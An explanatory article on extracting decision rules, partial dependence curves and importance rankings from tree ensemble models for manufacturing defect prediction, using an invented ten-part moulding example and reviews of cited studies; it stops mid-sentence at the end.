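# Rule-based explanations and partial dependence for tree ensemble models in manufacturing quality control

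## Factory quality data, tree ensembles and what an explanation claims

Factories that mould, etch or machine parts usually record the temperatures, pressures and times used to make each part, along with its inspection result. Manufacturers train machine learning models on these records to predict which parts will be defective. A common choice is a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the recorded values. Random forests and gradient boosting are the two best-known kinds of tree ensemble.

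Tree ensembles predict well, but a person can't understand one by reading it. An engineer who wants to know why the model flags a part, or which setting to change, needs a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate description of the model produced after training. In quality control, it usually consists of short if-then rules, curves that plot the prediction against one variable, or a ranking of the variables. To help on the shop floor, the explanation has to describe the model correctly, and the model has to describe the manufacturing process correctly. These two requirements are easy to confuse.

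### One row per part

Plastic injection moulding is a convenient example because the process is simple to picture. A screw inside a heated barrel melts plastic granules and pushes the melt into a closed mould. The machine then keeps up the pressure while the plastic cools, a stage called packing or holding. Because plastic shrinks as it cools, packing forces in a little extra melt to make up for the lost volume. Then the mould opens, the part comes out and the cycle starts again.

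If packing makes up too little of the shrinkage, the part can have a sink mark, a shallow dent in its surface. BASF's *Injection-Molding Problems in Engineering Thermoplastics*, a guide for technicians, places most sink marks where the part's wall thickens, since the thick section shrinks more and pulls the surface inwards. Its remedies include higher holding pressure, longer holding time and a cooler melt. Autodesk, which sells moulding simulation software, likewise lists short packing and a hot melt among the causes. It notes that sink marks do not affect a part's strength or function, but people regard them as severe defects because they catch the light.

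Longer packing helps only until the gate, the narrow opening into the mould, freezes and no more plastic can get in. To find that point, BASF advises raising the holding time in small steps and weighing the parts until their weight stops changing.

Each cycle adds one row to a table, whose last column is the label, pass or fail. *MouldIt* (Ayad, 2026) separates the machine settings, which stay fixed during a cycle, from the process parameters that the machine records as the cycle runs and from the signals of pressure, temperature and ultrasound sensors inside the mould. The distinction matters when somebody wants to act on a model. An operator can set the packing time directly, but the peak pressure inside the mould is a measurement that depends on the settings, the material and the state of the machine.

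Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, used a real table of this sort, covering 7,990 car windscreen side mouldings made over five weeks in the autumn of 2020, with 45 variables and a pass-or-fail column. Only 71 parts failed, fewer than one in a hundred. Failures are hard to spot by eye in the paper's sample rows. One failed part has a barrel temperature of 276.3 °C, practically the same as the good parts around it, while another failed at 286.1 °C. The same rows give an average screw speed near 292 and a maximum near 31, which cannot both be right in the same unit, so even the column names need checking against the machine.

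Other tables have more failures but less variety in their settings. *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Six Sigma Methodology for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 1,284 cycles from a line that makes washing-machine control panels, with 24 process settings and 22 defect labels. Defects appeared on 192 parts, and 24 parts had sink marks. The cycles came from eight machine setups, each with fixed settings, so any effect of packing time that a model finds in this table is based on at most eight different packing times.

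Public moulding data are scarce. Ayad started from one recorded cycle of a real part and generated all the other cycles, good and faulty, by distorting that recording.

With so few failures, accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a model finds defects. Hong and colleagues report 99.02% accuracy on 3,995 test parts, 40 of which were defective. The model caught 15 of the defective parts and raised 14 false alarms. Passing every part without a model would have been 99.00% accurate. Even a careful explanation of this model describes a classifier that misses 25 of the 40 defects.

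### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts parts into groups, one question at a time. The algorithm usually used to grow one starts with all the training parts, tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the split that best separates good parts from defective ones. It repeats the search inside each of the two groups until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth. Each final group, or leaf, gets one prediction. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each step and never revisits earlier splits. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, note the usual drawback, overfitting. The tree fits chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new parts.

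A small tree is easy to read because each path from the top to a leaf is one if-then sentence. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows a tree that predicts household income from survey answers, and four such sentences describe it completely. But the tree is not very accurate. On data outside the training set, it accounts for 28% of the variation in income (R² = 0.28), while an ensemble of 500 trees accounts for 55%.

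Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew many trees and predicted the class that received the most votes. The same greedy search on the same data would always give the same tree, so the method adds randomness in two places. Each tree gets its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original, which leaves out about a third of the examples. At each split, the algorithm can choose only among a few randomly selected variables. On a vowel recognition task, the individual trees had an average error of 30.4%, while the forest of 100 trees had an error of 3.4%. On glass samples, the figures were 36.9% and 20.6%.

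Breiman also proved an upper bound on a forest's error:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which their votes favour the right class, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees, roughly how far they succeed and fail on the same examples. The bound is loose, as Breiman says, but it implies that a designer should aim for strong trees that make different mistakes. This makes the forest harder to explain, because the trees differ by design and no single tree represents the rest.

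Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. It starts from a constant prediction, such as the average defect rate, and calculates the error for each part. It then grows a small tree to predict these errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction. It repeats this with the new errors, often for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost and LightGBM, the two programs that Hong and colleagues used, are fast implementations of this method.

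Tree ensembles no longer lead on tabular data as they once did. Their main rivals are tabular foundation models, neural networks that train once, typically on synthetic tables, and then predict on a new table without further training. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and one such foundation model on 3,030 data sets and found that none was dominant. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that foundation models led the public TabArena leaderboard by November 2026, ahead of tuned tree ensembles.

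Factory data show the same shift, with some qualifications. Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tested nine models on six semiconductor production data sets, and the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest error on all six. A tree ensemble came second each time, XGBoost on four sets and a random forest on two. On the etching data the gap was negligible, an average error of 13.36 against 13.39, and TabPFN-3.5 took much longer per prediction. In moulding, Ayad's results, all from synthetic cycles, depended on the sensors. With a single pressure sensor, random forests combined with a separate check for unknown defects sorted parts best when data were scarce, and a purpose-built neural network overtook them only from about 4,000 cycles. With a temperature sensor and two ultrasound sensors added, the network sorted best at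 every data set size Ayad tried except 16,000 cycles, where the forests matched it.

Factories still have reasons to run tree ensembles. One is that a program can collect the explicit thresholds in the trees, which pretrained networks lack, and turn them into rules that help explain the model.

A tree with six questions on every path has 2⁶ = 64 leaves, and therefore 64 sentences. Five hundred such trees have 32,000, the count that Liu and colleagues give for their income model. Reading them all would not help much, because each prediction combines 500 leaves, one from each tree. Breiman, whom Liu and colleagues quote, gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Haddouchi and Berrado point out that the procedure for building a forest is easy to follow, but the resulting model is a black box.

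### Ten invented parts

A model small enough to check by hand makes the difficulties easier to see. The ten moulded parts below are invented, and so is the model. Each part has a packing time t in seconds, a melt temperature T in °C and an inspector's verdict on sink marks. Parts 5, 6 and 7 are really defective. The model is an ensemble of three trees:

- Tree A votes "defect" if t is at most 2.0.
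- Tree B votes "defect" if T is above 245.
- Tree C votes "defect" if T is above 245 and t is at most 2.5.

A part's score is the share of the three trees that vote "defect". The model predicts "defect" when at least two of them do.

| Part | t (s) | T (°C) | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Score | Model's answer | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 230 | defect | good | good | 1/3 | good | good |
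| 2 | 1.5 | 235 | defect | good | good | 1/3 | good | good |
| 3 | 1.8 | 240 | defect | good | good | 1/3 | good | good |
| 4 | 2.2 | 235 | good | good | good | 0 | good | good |
| 5 | 2.2 | 250 | good | defect | defect | 2/3 | defect | defect |
| 6 | 2.4 | 250 | good | defect | defect | 2/3 | defect | defect |
| 7 | 2.8 | 250 | good | defect | good | 1/3 | good | defect |
| 8 | 2.8 | 255 | good | defect | good | 1/3 | good | good |
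| 9 | 3.0 | 255 | good | defect | good | 1/3 | good | good |
| 10 | 3.0 | 240 | good | good | good | 0 | good | good |

The model catches parts 5 and 6, misses part 7 and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 9 in 10. Passing every part would give an accuracy of 7 in 10.

The three trees are hand-made. A training algorithm given the same parts would need a measure of how mixed a group is, such as the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defective parts in the group. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. For all ten parts it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A split at 245 °C gives five cooler parts, all good, with impurity 0, and five hotter parts, three of them defective, with impurity 0.48. The average over the two groups is 0.24. The best split on packing time, at 2.0 s, gives an average of 0.34, so the algorithm would choose 245 °C, the split in tree B.

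If splitting continued, the next split would divide the five hot parts at 252.5 °C, because the three at 250 °C failed and the two at 255 °C passed. The finished tree classifies all ten parts correctly. Read as an explanation, it implies that a melt temperature between 245 and 252.5 °C causes sink marks and a higher one does not, which contradicts BASF's guide. Based on the guide, one would look instead at the long packing times of parts 8 and 9.

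Boosting uses the same split differently. In its simplest form, it starts by predicting the average, 0.3, for every part, which leaves an error of +0.7 on each defective part and −0.3 on each good one. A first tree that splits at 245 °C predicts the average error in each group, +0.3 for the hot parts and −0.3 for the cooler ones. If the algorithm adds a tenth of each average error to the starting prediction, the predictions become 0.33 and 0.27, and it fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

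No algorithm would learn tree A from these ten parts, since all three parts with t at most 2.0 are good. It represents the poor trees that a large ensemble can contain. Only tree A votes "defect" on parts 1, 2 and 3, so the other trees outvote it, but it still raises those parts' scores from 0 to 1/3.

The most important feature of the table is that no part combines short packing time with hot melt. Packing time and melt temperature tend to rise together (their correlation is 0.73), and the three parts with the shortest packing are all at 240 °C or below. Real tables have empty regions too. The control-panel line has 24 settings but only eight setups, so nearly every combination of settings is untried. The model still scores parts that combine short packing with hot melt. A part with t = 1.5 and T = 255 would get all three votes and a score of 1, higher than any of the ten parts. That score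 may well be right, since short packing and hot melt are the textbook conditions for sink marks, but none of the ten parts is evidence for it. Several explanation methods run the model on altered parts, some of which fall in this empty region.

### From explanation to model, from model to process

Three kinds of explanation are common. A decision rule is an if-then statement about a part, such as "if melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect". A partial dependence curve shows how the model's average prediction changes as one variable is set to different values, with each value applied to every part and the other variables left unchanged. An importance ranking orders the variables by how much the model's predictions depend on them. *Rule-based explanations based on ensemble machine learning for detecting sink mark defects* (2021) combined all three for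 moulded parts.

Each of these is first a statement about the model, and it can be false. Suppose we summarize the three-tree model with the rule "if melt temperature is above 245 °C, then defect". The rule picks out parts 5 to 9, but the model flags only 5 and 6, so they agree on 7 parts in 10. The rule agrees with the inspector's verdicts on 8 parts in 10. An engineer who tested it against the scrap record would be fairly pleased with it and would still misunderstand what the model does. The agreement between a simple rule set and the ensemble on unseen parts is called fidelity, and it can't be measured by comparing the rules with real outcomes.

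The other gap is between the model and the process. The plainest case is part 7, where the model's answer is wrong and even a perfect explanation of the model would only describe the error. But a model can also give right answers for wrong reasons, as the grown tree with its safe zone above 252.5 °C does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish reliability, which means that the predictions match the outcomes, from faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches the model. They argue that a model and its explanation can pass both checks without anyone having tested whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. The grown tree is an example. It matches all ten outcomes and its two splits explain it faithfully, but an operator who followed them might try to cure sink marks by heating the melt.

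One practical symptom of this gap is that models of the same data can have different partial dependence curves. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (2025) explains a random forest and a neural network that model the same moulding experiments, both with an average error below 0.05%. Its methods are model-agnostic: they need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on either. But nothing guarantees that two such models respond alike when one setting changes. *Partial Dependence through Stratification* (2019) plots partial dependence curves for several models of a single data set, and the curves differ in important ways. They cannot all show the variable's real effect, even if each is correct for its own model.

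A process can also change so that a model no longer fits it. Li and colleagues describe an etching line that introduced a new product under an unchanged recipe. Processing time, which had been only weakly linked to etch depth, became strongly linked to it, and the existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34. A ranking of that model's variables would probably have put processing time low both before and after the change. Both rankings would have described the model correctly, but the second would no longer have reflected the process.

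Researchers know the difference, but their wording often obscures it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) observes that authors treat their analyses as descriptions of a model and then imply that the effects they found also hold in the real world. It distinguishes auditing a model from drawing conclusions about a phenomenon, and finds that current methods conflate the two goals. On a production line, if the explanation does not fit the model, an analyst can get a better one from the same model in an afternoon, but if the model does not fit the process, somebody has to collect new data or run a trial on the machine.

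## Preparing the model, and the sink mark study that joined rules, curves and rankings

Part of the gap between a model and its process comes from assembling and splitting the data before training, so data preparation deserves as much scrutiny as the explanation.

### Splitting by run or date

Accuracy is only meaningful on parts that were not used in training, so the analyst sets some aside as a test set. Most people pick them at random, often a fifth of the table. A random split is too lenient for factory data. Two parts that leave the mould twenty seconds apart are made from the same granules at the same mould temperature, and they often share the same fault. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can score well by matching parts from the same run, without learning anything about the cause of the defect.

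For example, suppose that parts 5, 6 and 7 of the ten invented parts, all moulded at 250 °C, came from one run. If we hold out only part 6 and grow a tree on the other nine, the tree again marks the band between 245 and 252.5 °C as defective and classifies part 6 correctly. If we hold out the whole run, the training set has no defective parts, so the tree classifies every part as good and misclassifies all three held-out parts.

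The remedy is to keep each run whole, in either the training set or the test set, or to train on the earlier months and test on the later ones. A split by date is closer to real use, since a model on the line always predicts parts made after its training data ended. It would also expose a change like the new product on the etching line. Leaving out one machine setup at a time tests whether the model works on a setup that was not in its training data. Both kinds of split are awkward when failures are rare. Hong and colleagues had 71 failures in five weeks, and the last week might contain only a handful. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates helps in that case.

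Published studies often do not split their data by date. Greif, Ortner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Optimal Zero-Defect Manufacturing in Injection Molding*, modelled 5,912 cycles of a carbon-fibre-reinforced shell for cars, recorded at 20-second intervals, with 197 defective parts. They used 80% of the cycles for training and 20% for testing, with the same share of defects in each set. Because they did not split by date, neighbouring cycles probably ended up in both sets. They also retrained each model with 500 random seeds, and the scores barely changed, which is good evidence that randomness in training matters little. But they tested every retrained model on the same parts, so the narrow spread does not show how much the scores would vary on later production.

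### Values recorded too late

Leakage means that the training table contains information nobody would have at the time of prediction. An obvious example is a "sent to rework" column, which predicts defects almost perfectly and would top any importance ranking. It is useless because the factory fills it in only after someone has found the defect. Checking for leakage is tedious but simple. The analyst finds out when each column is filled in and drops it if that happens after the model has to make its prediction.

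Data cleaning can cause subtler leaks. Greif and colleagues filled gaps in the sensor readings by interpolating between the cycle before and the cycle after. They did not interpolate the quality labels, and they consider that enough to prevent leakage. It does protect the labels, but on a live line the next cycle has not happened yet, so the filled-in values are a little better than the line could supply.

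They also dropped columns with almost no correlation with the label before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test parts' labels influenced which variables the model received. I worry more that such a filter can discard useful variables. Their later analysis associates both very high and very low nozzle temperatures with defects. A variable that causes defects at both very high and very low values can have a correlation near zero, and the filter would then remove it before any explanation method could show its effect.

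A line with several stages can also distort the table by cutting the link between a cause and its result. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced product defect forecasting using partitioned attributes and ensemble machine learning*, studied a Chinese steel mill that casts slabs, inspects them and rolls the good ones into rails. Suppose casting goes badly and a fifth of the slabs in a batch crack. The inspectors scrap the cracked slabs, the mill rolls the rest, and every rail passes. The row for that batch pairs poor casting conditions with a perfect pass rate, and a model trained on many such rows learns that poor casting does no harm.

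Sun and colleagues split the variables into two groups at the slab inspection. One model predicts slab quality from the steelmaking and casting variables. A second uses the rolling variables and the share of slabs that passed to predict whether the batch contains a defective rail. On 2,383 batches of one rail grade, the split raised test accuracy from 88.39% to 92.69% for a random forest and from 71.89% to 79.15% for a single decision tree.

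The reasoning seems right to me, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. Accuracy is the only score, and its value depends on how many of the test batches contained defective rails. The paper also describes balancing the classes, by discarding some batches and duplicating others, before it describes the split. If the work was done in that order, copies of one batch could be in both the training and test sets. The mill's operators would also be reading rules from the single tree but a ranking from the forest. One of the joined rules has eight conditions on temperatures, casting speed, times and chemistry, and gives a 92% chance that the batch contains defective rails. The rule may be useful, but it does not explain the forest, because the tree was not trained to imitate it.

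### Rare failures and the alarm threshold

A common correction for rare failures is SMOTE, which adds synthetic defective parts on the lines between real ones. For example, it could add a part with 2.5 s of packing at 250 °C, halfway between parts 5 and 7. Analysts should apply SMOTE only to the training set, as Greif and colleagues did in their search for a threshold. They should also remove the synthetic parts before averaging any curve over the table, since no machine made them.

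A tree ensemble gives a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The default of 0.5 assumes that a missed defect and a false alarm cost the same. Let p be the probability that a part is defective. Passing the part costs, on average, p × (cost of a missed defect). Flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed defect)

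Greif and colleagues set the cost of a missed defect at €100 and of a false alarm at €0.50, because a false alarm only means inspecting the part again. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.5/100.5, or about 0.005. They instead tried 50 thresholds between 0 and 1 and found the lowest cost at 0.02. If the thresholds were evenly spaced, they were about 0.02 apart, so 0.02 was the lowest one above zero. A finer search might have found a lower threshold, but it might not have, since SMOTE raises the scores and the formula only holds for true probabilities.

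At that threshold the model missed 1.96 of 39 defective test parts on average and raised 85.5 false alarms among 1,144 good ones. CatBoost, a boosting program, missed 3.22 and raised 23.6 false alarms without SMOTE or a tuned threshold. The reported average costs were €226.76 for the first setup and €333.79 for the second, a saving of about a third. These figures do not support the abstract's claim of a saving of over 75%.

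A more useful baseline is re-inspecting every part without a model, which would cost €572 at these rates, or half a euro for each good part. CatBoost came first in the paper's main comparison of models, with 5.52 missed defects and 0.86 false alarms, which cost about €552. The best model by the usual scores therefore saved only about €20 until the threshold was changed.

The threshold also changes the rules that describe the model. With the usual majority vote, the three-tree model predicts "defect" exactly when melt temperature is above 245 °C *and* packing time is at most 2.5 s. If one vote is enough, it predicts "defect" when melt temperature is above 245 °C *or* packing time is at most 2.0 s. The model then catches all three defective parts but raises five false alarms. At Greif's costs, those false alarms would total €2.50, against €100 for one missed part. The trees are unchanged, but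 the new rule predicts a defect from short packing alone, although all three parts with short packing are good. An engineer should settle the threshold before extracting rules, and extract them again if it changes.

The user can avoid the second extraction if each rule carries a well-calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the parts given 0.2 are defective. The user can then move the threshold and keep the rules, as Obregon (2026) points out in *RCProb*. Raw scores are often not well calibrated. For example, six of the ten parts have a score of 1/3, but only one of the six is defective.

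### When a model is worth explaining

The final model should be tested on parts that were not used to make any of these choices. Using it should at least cost the factory less than either passing every part or re-inspecting every part.

A rule from a poor model can sound right even when the model provides no evidence for it. Tree A's explanation is a single rule, "if packing time is at most 2.0 s, then defect", which describes the tree perfectly. The rule also agrees with BASF's advice on sink marks, so it would sound right to a moulding engineer who already knew that advice. But the tree classifies only four of the ten parts correctly, which is worse than passing every part. It flags three good parts and misses all three defective ones.

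The same test can settle whether trees are the right model. They generally no longer lead on tabular data, as the leaderboard and the semiconductor results described earlier show, but Greif and colleagues conclude the opposite for moulding. They compared models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that were right. CatBoost reached 0.91, and SAINT, a neural network built for tables, reached 0.70. But they trained SAINT from scratch on a few thousand cycles and did not try a pretrained model, so their result does not show whether trees still lead. Obregon's more modest claim that tree ensembles are "strong predictors" still holds.

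Checking the tree ensemble against a pretrained model on the same split takes little effort. If the pretrained model finds clearly more defects, the trees have missed something in the data, and so will every rule taken from them. If the two perform about equally well, the trees are easier to explain.

### The sink mark study

Obregon, Hong and Jung combined three kinds of explanation in *Rule-based explanations based on ensemble machine learning for detecting sink mark defects* (*Journal of Manufacturing Systems*, 2021). The researchers, from Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research and Kyung Hee University, used data from an injection moulding machine in a Singapore model factory. They paired the recorded process conditions with the inspection results for sink marks on small plastic products, and ran two experiments on the data.

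The rule-based explanations (RBE) framework centres on simple decision rules taken from an accurate tree ensemble, and adds partial dependence plots and importance rankings. Obregon had already published RuleCOSI, which merges and shortens the rules of boosted tree ensembles trained on data with rare failures.

Rules, curves and rankings make up for each other's weaknesses. In the invented model, a part moulded at 250 °C scores 1 with up to 2.0 s of packing, 2/3 between 2.0 and 2.5 s, and 1/3 beyond that. The rule "if melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect" gives the same answer at 1.5 s as at 2.4 s, so it hides the drop in score at 2.0 s, which a curve over packing time would show. But the curve averages hot and cool parts together, so it hides the fact that short packing triggers an alarm only when the melt is hot, which the rule does show. With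 dozens of recorded variables instead of two, the ranking also narrows down which curves are worth drawing.

Obregon, Hong and Jung conclude that their approach is feasible, since both experiments yielded meaningful explanations in the form of simple rules, and the curves and rankings made the relationships easier to understand. Their conclusion does not cover the fidelity of the rules or whether operators who act on them get fewer sink marks. A model factory would be a good place to test the effect on sink marks.

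Later moulding work also combined methods, but different ones. Hong and colleagues set control ranges for the machine by combining a ranking based on SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the variables, with ICE curves, which show how one part's prediction changes as a single variable changes. Such methods can disagree, though, and *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* reports moulding experiments in which different methods gave the same variables different effects.

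### Die casting and carpets

Die casting, which forces molten metal into a mould under pressure, also needs readable models. *Rule-based visualization of faulty process conditions in the die-casting manufacturing* (2024) addresses rule sets that are still long and repetitive after extraction. Its tool, RuleLat, draws the rules as a lattice, a diagram that runs from general conditions to specific ones. If the three-tree model yielded two rules, "above 245 °C and at most 2.0 s" and "above 245 °C and at most 2.5 s", a list would print the temperature condition twice. The lattice shows it once, with both rules connected to it, so the reader can easily see that both alarms require a melt above 245 °C. The case study used records from a Korean die-casting company and covered three types of defect, labelled porosity, material and imprint. The diagram makes a large rule set easier to survey, but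 it doesn't show whether the rules are correct.

Carpet making is a harder case because the raw material varies from sheep to sheep. Forsberg, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Utilising Explainable Techniques for Quality Prediction*, worked with a New Zealand manufacturer to find out why some finished carpets were off-colour. Their dataset had 372 columns and covered 300 batches from three years. A person graded each carpet by eye and judged 90 of the batches off-colour. With more columns than batches, it is easy to find patterns that are only due to chance.

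The random forest outperformed a single decision tree only after variable selection. With all 372 variables, the tree reached an F1 of 0.71 and the forest 0.67. The Boruta algorithm then reduced the set, keeping a variable only if it regularly ranked above shuffled copies of the variables in a forest's importance ranking. With the remaining variables, the forest's F1 rose to 0.76, while the tree's was 0.70. That is a modest gain for giving up a model that people can read directly. The forest's precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.71, so it missed roughly three in ten off-colour batches.

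Forsberg and colleagues also weighed the errors the opposite way from Greif and colleagues. They consider a false alarm worse than a miss because they want to use the alarm early, to change a batch that is still in production. The right threshold depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. I think the two studies differ because changing a good batch can spoil it, whereas rechecking a good plastic shell takes very little effort.

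The team extracted a list of rules from the forest with TE2Rules, a program for tree ensembles. Several of the rules used columns that the team had calculated and added, such as the minimum or maximum across the components of a batch. The rules also separated the batches by product characteristics, and the company's technical experts could review the rules product by product. The team found some of the rules insightful but gives no figure for fidelity, so it is unclear how often the rules agreed with the forest.

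### Which displays people could read

Few researchers have asked production staff whether they can read such explanations. Gerling, Seiffer and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Visualization Concepts for Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2021), showed 15 displays to four quality engineers and ten other people, mostly students, nearly all with some background in machine learning. The artificial data described 1,000 parts, 97 of them defective, using five variables. Most defects occurred when variable 1 was above 90, and a few when variable 5 was above 18. Each participant watched recorded explanations of the displays and then chose a top three.

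A surrogate decision tree and a plain scatter plot tied for first place with six votes each. The surrogate was a small tree made to imitate the model, and the scatter plot showed one variable against time, with defective parts in red. Three of the four engineers voted for the scatter plot and one for the tree, while the others favored the tree by five votes to three. Engineers liked seeing when the defects occurred, because production changes over time.

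The engineers' favourite shows the raw records rather than explaining a model. It works well alongside a rule because anyone can use it to check whether the parts the rule describes really failed, and whether they all failed in the same week.

The SHAP summary plot, which shows a dot for every part and variable, received six votes as unhelpful, three of them from engineers. The partial dependence plot received four. Those four votes count less against partial dependence than they seem to, because the plot was a three-dimensional surface for two variables, and participants complained that they could not see all of it. A flat version with coloured bubbles came third among the favourites.

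The survey included only four engineers, and the data suited a surrogate tree unusually well because two thresholds explain nearly all the defects. The engineers were also asked whether they found a display understandable, but not tested on whether they drew the right conclusion from it. Gerling and colleagues could have checked this, because they had built the defects into the data themselves.

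## Extracting decision rules from a tree ensemble

The surrogate tree that tied for first in Gerling and colleagues' survey imitates an ensemble's predictions without using its internal structure. An analyst can also extract the if-then rules from the ensemble's trees and reduce them to a one-page list. Both approaches give engineers rules to check against experience, but they introduce different errors.

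### From paths to rules

To turn a tree into rules, a program starts at the top question and follows one branch down to a leaf. It writes down each condition on the way, joins the conditions with "and", and finishes with the leaf's answer. If a path tests the same variable twice, only the tighter limit matters, so "above 240 °C and above 245 °C" shrinks to "above 245 °C". Tree C of the ten-part example has three leaves and gives three rules:

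- If melt temperature is at most 245 °C, then good.
- If melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect.
- If melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is above 2.5 s, then good.

Trees A and B give two rules each, which makes seven in all, with "at most 245 °C, then good" appearing twice.

Rules from the same tree never overlap, because each part ends up in exactly one leaf, but rules from different trees do. In a forest of 500 trees, every part satisfies 500 rules, and these rules often predict different classes. For example, Part 1 satisfies the conditions of both "if packing time is at most 2.0 s, then defect" from tree A and "if melt temperature is at most 245 °C, then good" from trees B and C. The ensemble combines these predictions by vote, so no single rule gives its final prediction.

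Most of the rules are also near-copies of each other or contain irrelevant conditions. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) simulates 100 teams of ten players drawn from a squad of 20. A team wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2, so four short rules cover every outcome. A forest of 100 trees trained on these teams gave 1,923 sets of conditions, 1,835 of them different. Only eight different sets can be made from players 1 and 2 alone, so nearly all of the 1,835 must include a condition on a player who doesn't affect the result.

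In a boosted ensemble the raw rules are even less informative, because each leaf holds a number to add to the running prediction. The rule from the earlier boosting example, "if melt temperature is above 245 °C, add 0.03", doesn't classify the part as good or defective, so an extraction method has to work out a classification for each rule.

### Copying the answers or keeping the rules

The simpler approach is to train one small tree to copy the ensemble's predictions. The analyst runs the ensemble on the training parts, replaces the inspector's verdicts with its predictions, and fits the tree to the altered table. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this oracle coaching, with the ensemble as the oracle. The method needs only the predictions, so it works equally well on a neural network or a pretrained tabular model.

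On the ten parts, the ensemble predicts "defect" for parts 5 and 6 and "good" for the rest. The algorithm first splits at 245 °C, which leaves parts 5 to 9 on the hot side. Parts 5 and 6 had at most 2.4 s of packing and the other three had at least 2.8 s, so the next split falls halfway, at 2.6 s. The resulting tree agrees with the ensemble on all ten parts, but the ensemble's actual limit is 2.5 s. The tree would label a part moulded at 250 °C with 2.55 s of packing "defect", while the ensemble would label it "good". Because the ensemble can also label invented parts, the analyst can add some with packing times between 2.4 and 2.8 s, which moves the split towards 2.5 s.

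Rules extracted directly from the trees use the ensemble's thresholds. With three trees, the exact rule can be worked out by hand. The model predicts "defect" when at least two trees vote for it. Whenever tree C votes "defect", so does tree B, because B's condition is one of C's. The only possible pair without C is A and B, which requires a packing time of at most 2.0 s and a melt temperature above 245 °C, and any such part also meets C's conditions. The model therefore predicts "defect" if melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, and "good" otherwise. This rule matches the model for every possible part, not only the ten in the table.

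The rule does not preserve the model's four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) because it has only two outcomes. It puts part 7, which failed inspection with a score of 1/3, in the same group as parts 4 and 10, which passed with a score of 0. An inspector with time to recheck a few of the parts the rule passes therefore can't use it to choose which ones.

This reasoning works by hand because the three limits divide all possible parts into six rectangles, but three trees with 64 leaves each can combine in 64³ = 262,144 ways. Practical methods therefore select some of the rules or merge the trees step by step and prune as they go.

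### inTrees: measure, prune, select

Deng's program, inTrees, discards the predictions in the leaves and keeps only the conditions. Each tree in a random forest trains on a sample of the data, so a leaf's prediction may be based on only a few parts. inTrees gives each set of conditions a new outcome, the most common result among all the training parts that meet it. It then measures frequency (the share of parts that meet the conditions), error (the share of those parts with a result other than that outcome) and length (the number of conditions). The conditions in the three trees give the following results for the ten parts.

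| Conditions | Parts | Frequency | New outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t at most 2.0 | 1–3 | 0.3 | good | 0 |
| t above 2.0 | 4–10 | 0.7 | good | 0.43 |
| T at most 245 | 1–4, 10 | 0.5 | good | 0 |
| T above 245 | 5–9 | 0.5 | defect | 0.40 |
| T above 245 and t at most 2.5 | 5, 6 | 0.2 | defect | 0 |
| T above 245 and t above 2.5 | 7–9 | 0.3 | good | 0.33 |

Tree A's rule "if packing time is at most 2.0 s, then defect" now ends in "then good", because all three parts with short packing passed. The new rule describes the ten parts correctly but is bad advice, since those three parts also had a cool melt. The ensemble gives its highest score to a part with short packing and a hot melt.

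Next, inTrees prunes each rule. It leaves out one condition at a time, starting with the last, and calculates the relative increase in error:

increase = (error without the condition − error with it) / error with it

inTrees removes a condition from a rule if the relative increase in error is below a threshold such as 0.05. In Deng's example, a rule has an error of 0.100. Removing one condition raises the error to 0.104, a relative increase of 0.04, so inTrees drops it. Removing another raises the error to 0.2, a relative increase of 1, so inTrees keeps it. In the table above, pruning removes the temperature condition from the last rule. The shorter rule, "if packing time is above 2.5 s, then good", covers parts 7 to 10 and has an error of 0.25. In the team game, pruning removed an irrelevant player from the rule "if players 1, 2 and 19 are all out, then lose", and the rule's frequency rose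 from 0.07 to 0.22 with no errors.

Many of the pruned rules are still redundant. To pick a varied set, inTrees builds a table with one column per rule, marking each part 1 if it meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. It trains another random forest on this table, penalizing columns the forest has not used yet, with a larger penalty for longer rules. It then discards the rules whose columns the forest never uses.

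Finally, inTrees puts the rules in order. It takes the rule with the lowest error, preferring higher frequency and then shorter length in a tie. It removes the parts this rule covers, measures the other rules again on the remaining parts, and repeats. It stops when no rule beats simply predicting the most common result among the parts left. For the ten parts the list is:

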